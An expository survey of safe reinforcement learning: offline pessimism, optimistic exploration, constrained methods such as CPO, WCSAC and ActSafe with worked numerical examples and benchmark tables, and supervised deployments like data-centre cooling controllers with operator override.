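They tested the method on D4RL, a collection of recorded robot-control data, with four random seeds. It scored 79.2 on data from one partly trained policy for a simulated walker, slightly below the best earlier method's 81.3. On a mixture of random and expert data for the same robot, it scored 91.1, while no other method exceeded 2.7. However, on a mixture of mediocre and expert data for the Hopper robot, imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9, against 111.0 for conservative Q-learning.

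*Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) adds this penalty to a method for teams of agents that learn offline. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses the penalty's tendency to lower values too far. Kim and Oh compute targets from several recorded steps instead of one, which brings the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy, much as three-step returns made Rainbow partly on-policy in the whisky world. They report that their method consistently beats single-step methods on D4RL, and they prove that it performs at least as well as the behaviour policy.

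### Taking the smaller of two estimates

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced *clipped double Q-learning* for agents that can still collect new data. The agent trains two value networks and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target. If an action is worth 0 and the two estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smaller estimate averages about −0.56.

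In the full algorithm, called TD3, this tendency to err low offsets the tendency of a maximum to err high. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate from the first value network, and the target then uses the smaller of the two networks' estimates for that action. If the agent chose among ten equally good actions this way, its target would average about −0.05 instead of 1.54. The correction is less exact in practice because the two networks learn from the same data and targets, so their errors are not independent.

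Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimating an action's value to overestimating it because underestimates spread less. The agent chooses an overrated action and passes its value back to earlier states, whereas it tends to avoid an underrated one. But an agent that avoids an underrated action also gets no data that would correct the estimate.

The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the difference between them, as Nauman and Cygan (2023) point out in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*. Estimates of 7 and 3 therefore give 5 − 2 = 3, while estimates of 5 and 5 give 5. Taking the smaller estimate subtracts more when the networks disagree, which makes the method pessimistic about actions whose values are poorly known. Unlike CVaR, it does not measure the spread of outcomes, so an action with widely varying results incurs no penalty if the two networks agree on its value.

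Disagreement between two value networks offers little protection when the agent can't collect more data, because both may extrapolate to the same wrong value. SAC also takes the smaller of two estimates, yet in Kumar and colleagues' offline tests it scored −1.9 on expert data for HalfCheetah, where imitation scored 107. They also found that taking the minimum over an ensemble of value networks could still overestimate a policy's return. Clipped double Q-learning is still used, however. The 2025 thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* builds several of its methods on TD3, which includes it.

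### Close to the data, but not necessarily safe

Offline pessimism keeps an agent near its data, and the data may contain dangerous behaviour. Suppose the left-hand route at the junction passes an open stairwell, and its average return is 5 instead of 6 because robots sometimes fall there. The dataset contains evidence for going right, but at α = 0.5 conservative Q-learning still goes left because 90 of the 100 recorded trips did. A smaller α would let the agent choose the safer route but would also weaken the protection against actions with no data.

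Kumar describes a similar conflict on a line of squares between a start and a goal, where the behaviour policy moves in the wrong direction 90% of the time. An agent that has to match these proportions will rarely reach the goal, and its chance of doing so approaches zero as the line gets longer. But if the constraint is relaxed everywhere, the agent may rely on overrated actions in squares where the data cover only one direction, so no single strength of constraint suits every square.

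His group's algorithm, BEAR, allows any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than negligible probability. On the line, the agent may then always choose the correct direction, which the behaviour policy takes 10% of the time. At the junction, such an agent could go right. This kind of constraint separates rare actions from missing ones, but it still permits dangerous actions that appear in the data. The agent then has to learn which actions to avoid from the recorded rewards, which may show no sign of the danger, as with 20 lucky trips by route B.

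A dataset of cautious behavior can cause the opposite problem. Careful drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so their records may contain almost no emergency stops. A pessimistic agent trained on these records would give emergency braking a low value or rule it out, even when a child runs into the road. Kumar and colleagues also note that a learned policy may reach unfamiliar states during testing. Conservative Q-learning applies its penalty only in recorded states, so it gives no direct protection in others.

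The word "safe" in this literature can obscure these limits. Kumar and colleagues prove what they call a *safe policy improvement*, meaning that the learned policy's expected return is, with high probability, at most a stated amount below the behaviour policy's. If the behaviour policy causes one injury in every hundred trips, a policy that causes just as many can satisfy the guarantee. The same is true of Kim and Oh's result, since a policy can perform at least as well as the behaviour policy and still cause harm that the rewards don't measure. Designers who want a safe policy from offline data therefore need to know how the people or machines that produced the data behaved, as well as how much data there is.

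### Seeking the unknown

An agent that can still collect data may have reason to be optimistic instead, because a pessimistic agent would never find a shortcut behind a door it hasn't opened.

One optimistic method uses a *bootstrapped ensemble*, a set of value estimates trained on differently resampled data. ("Bootstrapped" is used here in its statistical sense of resampling, not in the sense of updating one estimate from another.) Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, picks one estimate at random for each episode and follows it throughout. If three of ten estimates value the door higher than the known corridor, the robot heads for the door in about 30% of episodes. As the robot gathers data, the estimates converge and it stops exploring. Following one estimate for a whole episode lets the robot carry out a long exploratory plan, which ε-greedy exploration would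 keep interrupting with random moves.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) turns uncertainty into value more directly. It applies a risk-seeking exponential utility to the agent's epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the environment due to ignorance, rather than to the randomness of its returns. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value is μ + σ²/(2τ), where a smaller τ makes the agent more optimistic.

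Suppose the robot estimates that the corridor is worth 8, with no uncertainty, and that the door is worth 5, with a standard deviation of 4. At τ = 2, the door's value is 5 + 16/4 = 9, so the robot opens it. If visits reduce the standard deviation to 2 and leave the mean at 5, the value falls to 6 and the robot returns to the corridor. The algorithm adds this bonus to the estimated reward at each step, and bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. The algorithm also adjusts τ during training to keep the optimism no greater than its theory requires.

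O'Donoghue tested the algorithm on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must choose the correct one of two actions at every step to reach a reward in the far corner. At a depth of 14, random choices succeed about once in 16,000 episodes, and at a depth of 50 about once in 10^15. An ordinary actor-critic solved depths up to about 14 within 100,000 episodes, and Bootstrapped DQN up to about 50. The epistemic-risk-seeking agent solved depths up to 100, and in a longer test it reached the goal at a depth of 250 in 99 of 100 runs. The advantage was smaller on Atari, where the agent used about 1.8 times fewer frames to match the best median score of a comparable actor-critic.

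Optimism and pessimism can also work together in one off-policy agent. Nauman and Cygan's Dual Actor-Critic has a pessimistic actor, which supplies the target policy, and an optimistic actor, which collects the data and favours actions for which the value networks give different estimates. Across 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, it learned faster and reached higher scores than comparable agents that handle uncertainty differently. This arrangement suits a simulator better than a physical robot, because the optimistic actor controls the robot during training, even though the designers would deploy the pessimistic one.

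### When a failure is final

Optimistic exploration can be faster but still unacceptable, because its advantage depends on the agent surviving its mistakes. In O'Donoghue's theory for a table of values, the bound on regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average loss per step. But the theory assumes that every episode starts afresh, whatever happened in the last one, as in DeepSea, where a wrong turn wastes only one episode.

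Suppose the robot earns a reward of 8 on each of its next 1,000 trips. The unopened door has an 80% chance of leading to a shortcut that adds 1 to every trip, and a 20% chance of leading to a stairwell that the robot would fall down. If someone can carry the robot back up, with a penalty of 50, opening the door gains 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 50 = 790 on average. If the fall destroys the robot, it loses the 8,000 it would have earned, so opening the door loses 0.2 × 8,000 − 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 on average.

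A better shortcut would reverse this result. If it added 3 to every trip, opening the door would gain 800 on average even if a fall were fatal, although one robot in five would still be destroyed. If the robot could fall on somebody, its designers might reject the gamble no matter how many trips it could speed up. The danger also grows with the number of unknowns, because an optimistic agent looks for them.

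*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) warns that an over-optimistic estimate can lead an agent into unsafe states. It proposes an agent that is cautious at first and explores more optimistically over the long run. When the agent evaluates its policy, it assumes it will take the actions with the lowest estimated values more often than the policy specifies, and it reduces this assumed difference as it gains experience. For example, if two equally likely actions have estimated values of 5 and −5, the agent might assume a 73% chance of taking the worse one and value the state at −2.3 instead of 0.

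In their convergence theorem, however, the allowance is zero in any state that the agent has visited less often than the average state, so the extra caution is missing where the agent has the least data. The method also relies on the agent's estimates to identify the worst actions. If the agent has wrongly given a fatal action a high estimate, the method treats that action as good, and the agent may not discover the error until it takes the action.

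## Navigation with safety limits: off-policy and on-policy methods compared

In most of the examples so far, the designers expressed harm as a negative reward, so an agent could accept an accident if it earned enough reward elsewhere. *Constrained reinforcement learning* counts harm separately, as a *cost* that the agent receives at every step along with the reward, such as 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The designers set a limit d, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. The designers then decide how many collisions they will accept, rather than how many points of progress a collision is worth.

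Because the limit applies to an average, individual episodes can exceed it often. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two steps, where each move earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice, for a cost of 2. If the limit applied instead to the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes, an agent that treats both steps alike could move with a probability of only about 0.31.

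### A penalty that adjusts itself

Most algorithms for this problem use a *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. If J_R is a policy's expected return and J_C its expected total cost, the agent maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where the *multiplier* λ is at least 0 and sets the penalty per unit of cost. For a policy that exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes this quantity as low as we like. For a policy within the limit, the lowest value is at λ = 0 and equals J_R. The policy that does best against the least favourable λ is therefore the solution to the constrained problem. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which it raises when the cost is above the limit and lowers when the cost is below it.

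Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 10. Its expected return per episode is 20v − v², its expected cost is 5v, and the limit is 25. With no penalty it drives at 10 and has a cost of 50. The best speed within the limit is 5. For a given λ, the best speed is 10 − 2.5λ, so the correct multiplier is 2. The algorithm doesn't know this, so it starts at 0. After each round, it adds 0.02 times the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit:

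| Round | λ | Speed | Expected cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.75 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 6.58 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 5.38 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 5.02 | 25.1 |

The robot exceeds the limit in every round, because only an excess can raise λ. Each point of excess adds 0.02, so raising λ from 0 to 2 takes 100 points of excess in total.

A larger adjustment shortens this phase but can cause more like it later. The table assumes that the robot finds the best speed for each λ immediately, whereas a real policy takes many updates to change. If the robot moves only halfway to the best speed in each round and the adjustment is 0.1 instead of 0.02, the expected costs are about 50, 34, 21, 17, 20, 25 and 27. The multiplier λ overshoots while the robot is still slowing down, so the robot becomes slower than necessary. Then λ falls until the robot breaks the limit again.

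Starting with a high λ would avoid the violations in this example, because the robot would begin by standing still and then speed up. However, the robot in the example already knows how its speed affects the cost. An untrained agent doesn't know which actions lead to collisions, so even a very high penalty cannot steer it away from those actions until it has had some collisions.

### The navigation tasks

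OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing constrained methods, in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023 with similar tasks. A simple robot drives across a flat area and senses its distance from nearby objects through lidar-like readings. In PointGoal1, it has to reach a target while avoiding fixed obstacles. In PointButton1, it has to press the correct one of several buttons while also avoiding moving obstacles. The robot earns reward for getting closer to its target and a bonus for reaching it. It incurs a cost of 1 for unsafe behaviour, such as hitting an obstacle, entering a dangerous area or pressing the wrong button.

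A collision in these tasks doesn't damage the robot or end the episode, so the tasks test whether an agent can keep frequent, recoverable harm below a limit. If the limit is 10 unsafe steps in a 400-step episode, an agent can meet it while behaving unsafely on 2.5% of its steps. That rate would be far too high if the obstacles were people.

### On-policy methods

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, collects a batch of experience with its current policy and estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state. These estimates usually combine observed rewards with a bootstrapped value for the rest of the episode. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and discards the batch. The version with a Lagrangian penalty also estimates an advantage for cost, multiplies it by the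 penalty multiplier λ, and subtracts the result from the advantage for reward. It can adjust λ using the cost measured in the batch, so errors in its learned cost values don't directly affect λ.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts the new policy's cost before each update. The prediction is the old policy's cost plus the new policy's average cost advantage divided by 1 − γ. If the old policy has a cost of 20, the limit is 25 and γ = 0.99, the average cost advantage can be at most 0.05. CPO takes this average over states that the old policy visited, so the prediction is reliable only if the new policy visits similar ones. CPO therefore also limits how far the policy can change in one update.

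Researchers disagree about whether this makes CPO safe during training. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts it among the few constrained methods that offer a guarantee during learning, though only for expected total cost. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lists it among methods that do not ensure safety during learning. CPO's theory bounds the cost after each update, but the bound can be loose. It allows the cost to exceed the limit by √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where δ limits the change in policy and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, the allowed excess is 14, so a policy with a limit of 25 could have a cost of 39. The bound also assumes accurate advantage estimates, which an agent rarely has early in training.

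### Off-policy methods with risk-averse costs

Yang and colleagues prefer off-policy learning because it reuses past experience and therefore needs fewer interactions. Their algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), extends soft actor-critic (SAC). It keeps a replay buffer and trains one critic for reward and another for cost. The cost critic estimates the mean and variance of future costs. From these, WCSAC calculates the CVaR, the average of the highest costs, using a normal approximation. For the worst 10%, the CVaR is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. An action with a mean cost of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 has a CVaR of about 13.3, which exceeds a limit of 10 even though the mean is below it. WCSAC raises λ whenever the estimated CVaR is above the limit.

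McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that this caution can stop an agent from finding the safe solution. In their maze, a short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a long route always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5. If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short route's mean cost is 4.7, so a risk-neutral agent can use it. An agent that judges a route by its worst 5% of episodes should take the long one. WCSAC learned to do so in only 60% of runs, and in 30% when the guard appeared 10% of the time. In its failed runs, the agent could get stuck and take neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the long route's cost.

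Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), by McCarthy and colleagues, adds a separate exploration policy to WCSAC. Several critics estimate the reward and the cost of each action. During exploration, ORAC raises the reward estimate and lowers the cost estimate in proportion to how much the critics' estimates differ. If the estimates of an action's CVaR average 12, with a disagreement of 3, ORAC might use 9 and treat the action as within a limit of 10. With this change, the agent found the long route in all runs at the 15% setting and in 80% of runs at the 10% setting.

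ORAC is therefore risk-averse about chance outcomes but optimistic about both reward and danger where its estimates are uncertain. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that neither ORAC nor WCSAC guarantees safe exploration. Both are designed to produce a policy that is safe at deployment.

### What the experiments compare

McCarthy and colleagues also tested three off-policy methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks: SAC with a Lagrangian penalty on average cost, WCSAC and ORAC. Each agent trained for 5 million steps with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 10 per episode. The number after a method's name is the fraction of worst episodes that it was trained to keep within the limit. The table gives averages from 100 test episodes per seed:

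| Task and method | Reward | Mean cost | Worst 50% | Worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| PointGoal1, WCSAC-0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| PointGoal1, ORAC-0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| PointGoal1, WCSAC-0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| PointGoal1, ORAC-0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
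| PointButton1, WCSAC-0.5 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| PointButton1, ORAC-0.5 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| PointButton1, WCSAC-0.25 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| PointButton1, ORAC-0.25 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

The risk-averse agents had far lower costs than SAC-Lagrangian, and on PointGoal1 they earned more than 90% as much reward. But SAC-Lagrangian failed to meet even its own weaker requirement of a mean cost of at most 10, exceeding it by a wide margin on both tasks. The gap in cost therefore reflects this failure as well as the difference in how the methods treat risk.

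The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are much smaller. ORAC-0.5 meets its limit on PointButton1 and WCSAC-0.5 does not, but the 2.3-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors if the reported spreads are standard deviations across seeds. How the agent calculates CVaR mattered more. McCarthy and colleagues had replaced WCSAC's calculation with an easier one to optimise. In a separate test on PointButton1 with five seeds, the replacement cut the average cost of the worst half of episodes from 25.8 to 13.0, while the reward fell from 16.2 to 14.6.

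The table shows results for trained policies, and McCarthy and colleagues do not report the total number of violations during training. Their graphs show that ORAC had a lower cost than WCSAC early in training on PointGoal1. However, the graphs come from separate evaluation runs, so they may not reflect the collisions that the optimistic exploration policy caused while collecting data.

The experiment doesn't compare off-policy with on-policy learning either, because all three methods are off-policy. On Safety Gym, As and colleagues compared their own method with CPO, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) did the same on other simulated robots. In both cases the new method caused fewer violations during training than CPO, but it also differed from CPO in ways unrelated to data reuse. We can't tell from these results whether PPO with a Lagrangian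 penalty or WCSAC would cause fewer collisions on the way to an equally safe policy. Combining scores from separate papers would also be misleading, because McCarthy and colleagues shortened the episodes and lengthened the simulator's time steps to speed up training.

A fair test would need the same tasks, limits and starting knowledge for both kinds of method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) describes a useful protocol of adjusting the methods until their final policies are about equally safe, then comparing their rewards and the number of violations each caused during training. Without this adjustment, an agent can appear safer in training only because it learned a more cautious policy.

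### Fewer steps, less reliable estimates

Reusing data can reduce total harm even if each step is more likely to be unsafe. Suppose an on-policy agent needs 10 million steps to learn a task and behaves unsafely on 1% of them, while an off-policy agent needs 1 million and behaves unsafely on 4%. The on-policy agent takes 100,000 unsafe steps and the off-policy agent takes 40,000. Yang and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Ha and colleagues in which SAC-Lagrangian learned a policy that met its limit on average with few violations. Whether an off-policy agent causes less harm on a given task depends on both how many steps it needs and how often those steps are unsafe.

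The disadvantage of off-policy learning is that the agent may have to evaluate its new behaviour using data from its old behaviour. If a robot learns to cut a corner that it used to drive around, its replay buffer initially holds little experience of the corner. Its cost critic then extrapolates, and the policy may change again before enough new data arrive to correct the estimate. An on-policy agent measures the cost of its latest policy directly in each batch, although its advantage estimates can still be wrong.

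Choosing actions by learned values makes these errors worse. The dangerous errors are overestimates of reward and underestimates of cost, because an agent that maximises estimated reward minus an estimated penalty favours actions with those errors. If ten actions all have a true cost of 10 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest estimate averages about 5.4.

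Taking the smaller of two estimates guards against overestimating rewards, but doing the same for costs would make the agent less cautious. WCSAC takes the smaller of two reward estimates but, in its original version, has only one estimate of the cost distribution. CVaR accounts for variation in an action's outcomes, but not for errors in the distribution the critic has learned.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC also adjusts its multiplier using the critic's estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail risk early in training, the penalty stays too low and the agent exceeds the limit. In the speed example, if the critic's estimate were half the true cost, it would be 25 at full speed. This equals the limit, so λ would stay at 0 and the robot would keep driving at full speed, with a true cost of 50. Adjusting λ from measured costs would correct this. *Conservative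 Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) similarly attributes unstable multipliers in earlier off-policy methods to inaccurate cost estimates.

The original version of WCSAC also assumes normally distributed costs, which Armengol Urpí and colleagues blamed for WCPG's fast driving. In the maze with a 10% chance of a guard, the short route's CVaR for the worst 5% is about 14.9 under this assumption, but the true figure is 20. With a limit of 15, the original WCSAC would therefore accept a route that breaks the limit on one trip in ten.

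*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested a version of WCSAC with this assumption on four simulated walking and running robots, and compared it with another off-policy method, OQ-SAC. The limit of 25 applied to the worst 10% of episodes. WCSAC met it with every seed on two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. OQ-SAC met it with every seed on those two and Hopper, and with four of five seeds on Walker2d. Most of these results come from three seeds. The WCSAC version also used a fixed multiplier of 5, so the results don't show how well the adaptive penalty that Yang and colleagues designed works.

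### Critics that overestimate danger

Bharadhwaj and colleagues addressed underestimated costs by making the critic pessimistic. Their *conservative safety critic* estimates the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. They reverse the sign of the penalty in conservative Q-learning, so training raises the estimated probability of failure for actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions common in the data.

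Suppose 10% of the recorded actions in a state were sharp turns, and the ordinary training target for a sharp turn's failure probability is 2%. If the policy now turns sharply half the time and the pessimism weight is 0.05, the estimate settles at 0.02 + 0.05 × (0.5/0.1 − 1), or 22%. If the policy still turned sharply 10% of the time, the estimate would stay at 2%. The critic is therefore most pessimistic where the policy has moved away from its data, which is where an ordinary cost estimate is least reliable.

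Before acting, the agent samples an action from its policy and checks whether the action's estimated risk is below a threshold. If not, it samples again, up to 100 times. If every sample is too risky, it takes the least risky one. The threshold becomes stricter when failures were frequent in the previous round of training. The agent also limits how far its policy can change in one update, as CPO does. Its critic can learn from old or offline data, while its policy learns from fresh data, so the method combines off-policy and on-policy learning.

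The method requires a signal when a failure happens, but no map of the hazards and no safe starting policy. Its guarantee is limited. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each update stays below a stated bound. That bound includes the same loose term as CPO's, which can easily exceed 1. Unless the critic's pessimism cancels the term, the bound then places no limit on the probability. They also prove that if the permitted failure rate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of time, total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps. A run four times as long may therefore have about twice as many failures.

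They tested the method in five simulated settings, including navigation around traps, a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk. They report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. CPO's failure rate also fell to near zero, but later. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, their agent failed quite often at first, and its failure rate fell below the stricter thresholds only after about 500 episodes. On the walking task, all the other methods started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing, and it is unclear from the description whether theirs did too.

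### Expanding a set of safe policies

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, starts from policies that the designers already know to be safe and gradually adds others. It learns a model that predicts how the environment responds to each action, and it estimates the model's uncertainty. It permits a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the limit in every version of the environment consistent with the data collected so far.

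If the limit is 25 and the plausible costs of a new route range from 10 to 30, ActSafe excludes the route, even though the midpoint of 20 is below the limit. If more data narrow the range to between 14 and 24, the route becomes available. To narrow such ranges quickly, the agent first ignores the task's reward and chooses the permitted policies its model is most uncertain about. It later uses the enlarged set of policies to pursue the reward. Unlike ORAC, ActSafe combines optimism about what it might learn with pessimism about what might cause harm.

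The theory guarantees that, with a chosen high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. An episode's actual cost can still exceed the limit by chance. The designers must supply at least one safe policy and the cost function. They must also assume that the environment responds smoothly to small changes in state and action, and that the model's uncertainty ranges contain the true values.

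In two small control tasks, with a model close to the one in the theory, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version without the pessimism violated the limits but achieved a higher reward afterwards. For Safety Gym tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the model with a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by their disagreement. The networks' predictions can be similar and still be wrong, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. ActSafe had substantially fewer violations than CPO, LAMBDA and a third method, though its reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's.

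All the methods in that comparison began by collecting data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues describe this as a realistic stand-in for a supervised trial period. On a physical robot, however, somebody would have to make those steps safe by other means, and a count of safety violations that starts afterwards leaves out the period when the agent has learned least.

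### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets a stricter standard, which is that the agent must never visit an unsafe state during training. A behaviour policy collects all the data, and an off-policy algorithm learns a better policy from it. The method assumes that the behaviour policy stays within a known safe set. This policy can come from hand-written rules, an existing controller or a dataset without unsafe states. It doesn't have to perform well, but it must be random enough to try different safe actions.

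The learned policy gives each action a probability proportional to b × exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and b is its probability under a slightly smoothed version of the behaviour policy. Larger values of τ reduce the effect of Q and keep the learned policy closer to the behaviour policy. A matching penalty in the training targets limits the influence of actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes.

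Lim and colleagues prove that the learning equation has a single solution, but the resulting policy can still be unsafe because the smoothing gives every action a small probability, including unsafe ones. Suppose that, as in the offline cliff walk, an untried step off the cliff still has its starting estimate of 0, while three safe actions have estimates of −5. If the smoothed behaviour policy gives that step a probability of 1% and τ = 1, the learned policy steps off the cliff about 60% of the time.

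Lim and colleagues tested their method on two simple tasks in which this problem is less likely to appear. The standard form of FrozenLake, a small gridworld with holes, gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so a starting estimate of 0 already makes untried actions look as bad as possible. CartPole, the pole-balancing task, gives a positive reward for every step. On FrozenLake, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same safe data. On CartPole, it usually kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with similar returns. But it performed poorly when it had to estimate a behaviour policy for continuous actions from a dataset. They also accept that a practical behaviour policy may have a small chance of reaching unsafe states.

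### Can an agent train safely without prior knowledge?

García and Fernández argued that an agent in a high-risk environment needs outside knowledge to avoid every undesirable state, and the newer papers largely agree. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures is impossible if the agent learns purely online and its only safety information is a signal that it has failed. Safety without prior knowledge is unrealistic, according to As and colleagues. Yang and colleagues say that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly satisfy a safety constraint while exploring.

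An agent that has to act without any data to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones can't be guaranteed to stay safe. Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two identical doors, and there is an open stairwell behind one of them. The stairwell is on the left in one possible building and on the right in another. The robot has no data that distinguish the buildings, so always picking the left door fails in the first and always picking the right door fails in the second. A random choice has a 50% chance of failing in each. Pessimism doesn't help, because the robot has equal reason to be pessimistic about both doors.

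The robot could stay where it is, but its designers would have to know that waiting is safe. For a helicopter in flight, doing nothing may cause a crash. No algorithm can therefore guarantee zero failures in every possible environment. An agent may still train without an accident in a particular environment, through luck or because nothing there is dangerous, but it cannot predict this.

The required knowledge can be modest. If a robot passes a wall with 1 metre to spare at a speed of 2, and its designers know that each extra unit of speed reduces the gap by at most 0.4 metres, the robot can safely try a speed of 4, because the gap will be at least 0.2 metres. Without a bound on how quickly the gap can shrink, one safe pass doesn't establish whether a faster one would be safe. ActSafe relies on assumptions of this general kind to assess policies it hasn't tried.

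The claim also depends on what counts as a violation. If harm comes in small, repairable units and the limit is 25 per episode, a supervisor can stop each episode when its total harm reaches 25. This keeps every episode within the limit, even though neither the supervisor nor the agent has information about where the hazards are. For this to work, the designers have to know that stopping is safe and that no single step can do more harm than the remaining allowance. It doesn't help with the stairwell, where the first unit of harm destroys the robot.

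Obtaining prior knowledge may itself be dangerous. As and colleagues suggest getting the initial safe policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. If the simulator leaves out a hazard, or the demonstrators avoided harm only by luck, the supposedly safe set may contain an unsafe policy. The agent can then cause harm in its first episode even if it follows the method exactly.

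## Building cooling and code suggestions: learning from live systems

Engineers who add a learning agent to a working plant can fall back on the existing controller, a policy they already trust, if the agent does badly. Google relied on this when it automated the cooling of its data centres. Its first system, from 2016, only recommended settings, and managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the resulting savings at around 40% of the energy used for cooling.

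In 2018 Google let a successor control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discards any combination whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then picks the most efficient one that meets its safety constraints. The data centre's local controller checks the command against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the system breaks a constraint, the plant moves smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can take over at any time, which returns control to the old rules.

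Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which gave up some savings, but savings still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao mention no failures, but they don't report how many times the fallbacks took over, so their account is better evidence about the design than about its safety record. The system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example without a public primary source, because a controller can also choose actions from predictions without learning a policy.

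### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in much more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested it on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent, called BCOOLER, set 12 quantities, including each chiller's water temperature (between 40 and 52 °F), the flow through the pumps, and the number of chillers and cooling towers running. Ordinary controllers then adjusted the equipment to match these settings.

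Every five minutes, the agent generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect 59 fixed limits on its actions. Ten neural networks predict each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that must stay within limits, such as water temperature. The agent removes any combination whose average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeds a limit. For example, if the water must not get warmer than 45 °F and the average predicted peak is 44.2 °F, the combination passes when the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, which gives 44.7 °F, but fails when the standard deviation is 1 °F, which gives 45.2 °F.

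On 95% of steps, the agent adds one standard deviation to each remaining combination's predicted energy use and takes the lowest total. On the other 5% it explores, subtracting the standard deviation and choosing at random in a way that favours lower results. For example, one combination might have a predicted power use of 500 kW with a standard deviation of 30, and another 510 kW with a standard deviation of 5. The agent normally takes the second, because 515 is less than 530. When it explores, it is more likely to take the first, because 470 is less than 505. The agent is therefore optimistic about energy use when it explores, but it is always pessimistic about the limits and never picks a combination that failed the checks.

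The agent's training targets are the energy use and the highest or lowest sensor readings measured after each action, so it doesn't bootstrap. It retrains every day on the data collected so far. Luo and colleagues avoided off-policy updates partly because such updates are known to cause problems with recorded data.

By default, the plant followed its old rules, and the agent took over only after an operator switched it on. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no acceptable action. The researchers or the building-management company could also switch the agent off by hand, and it then stayed off until Trane switched it back on.

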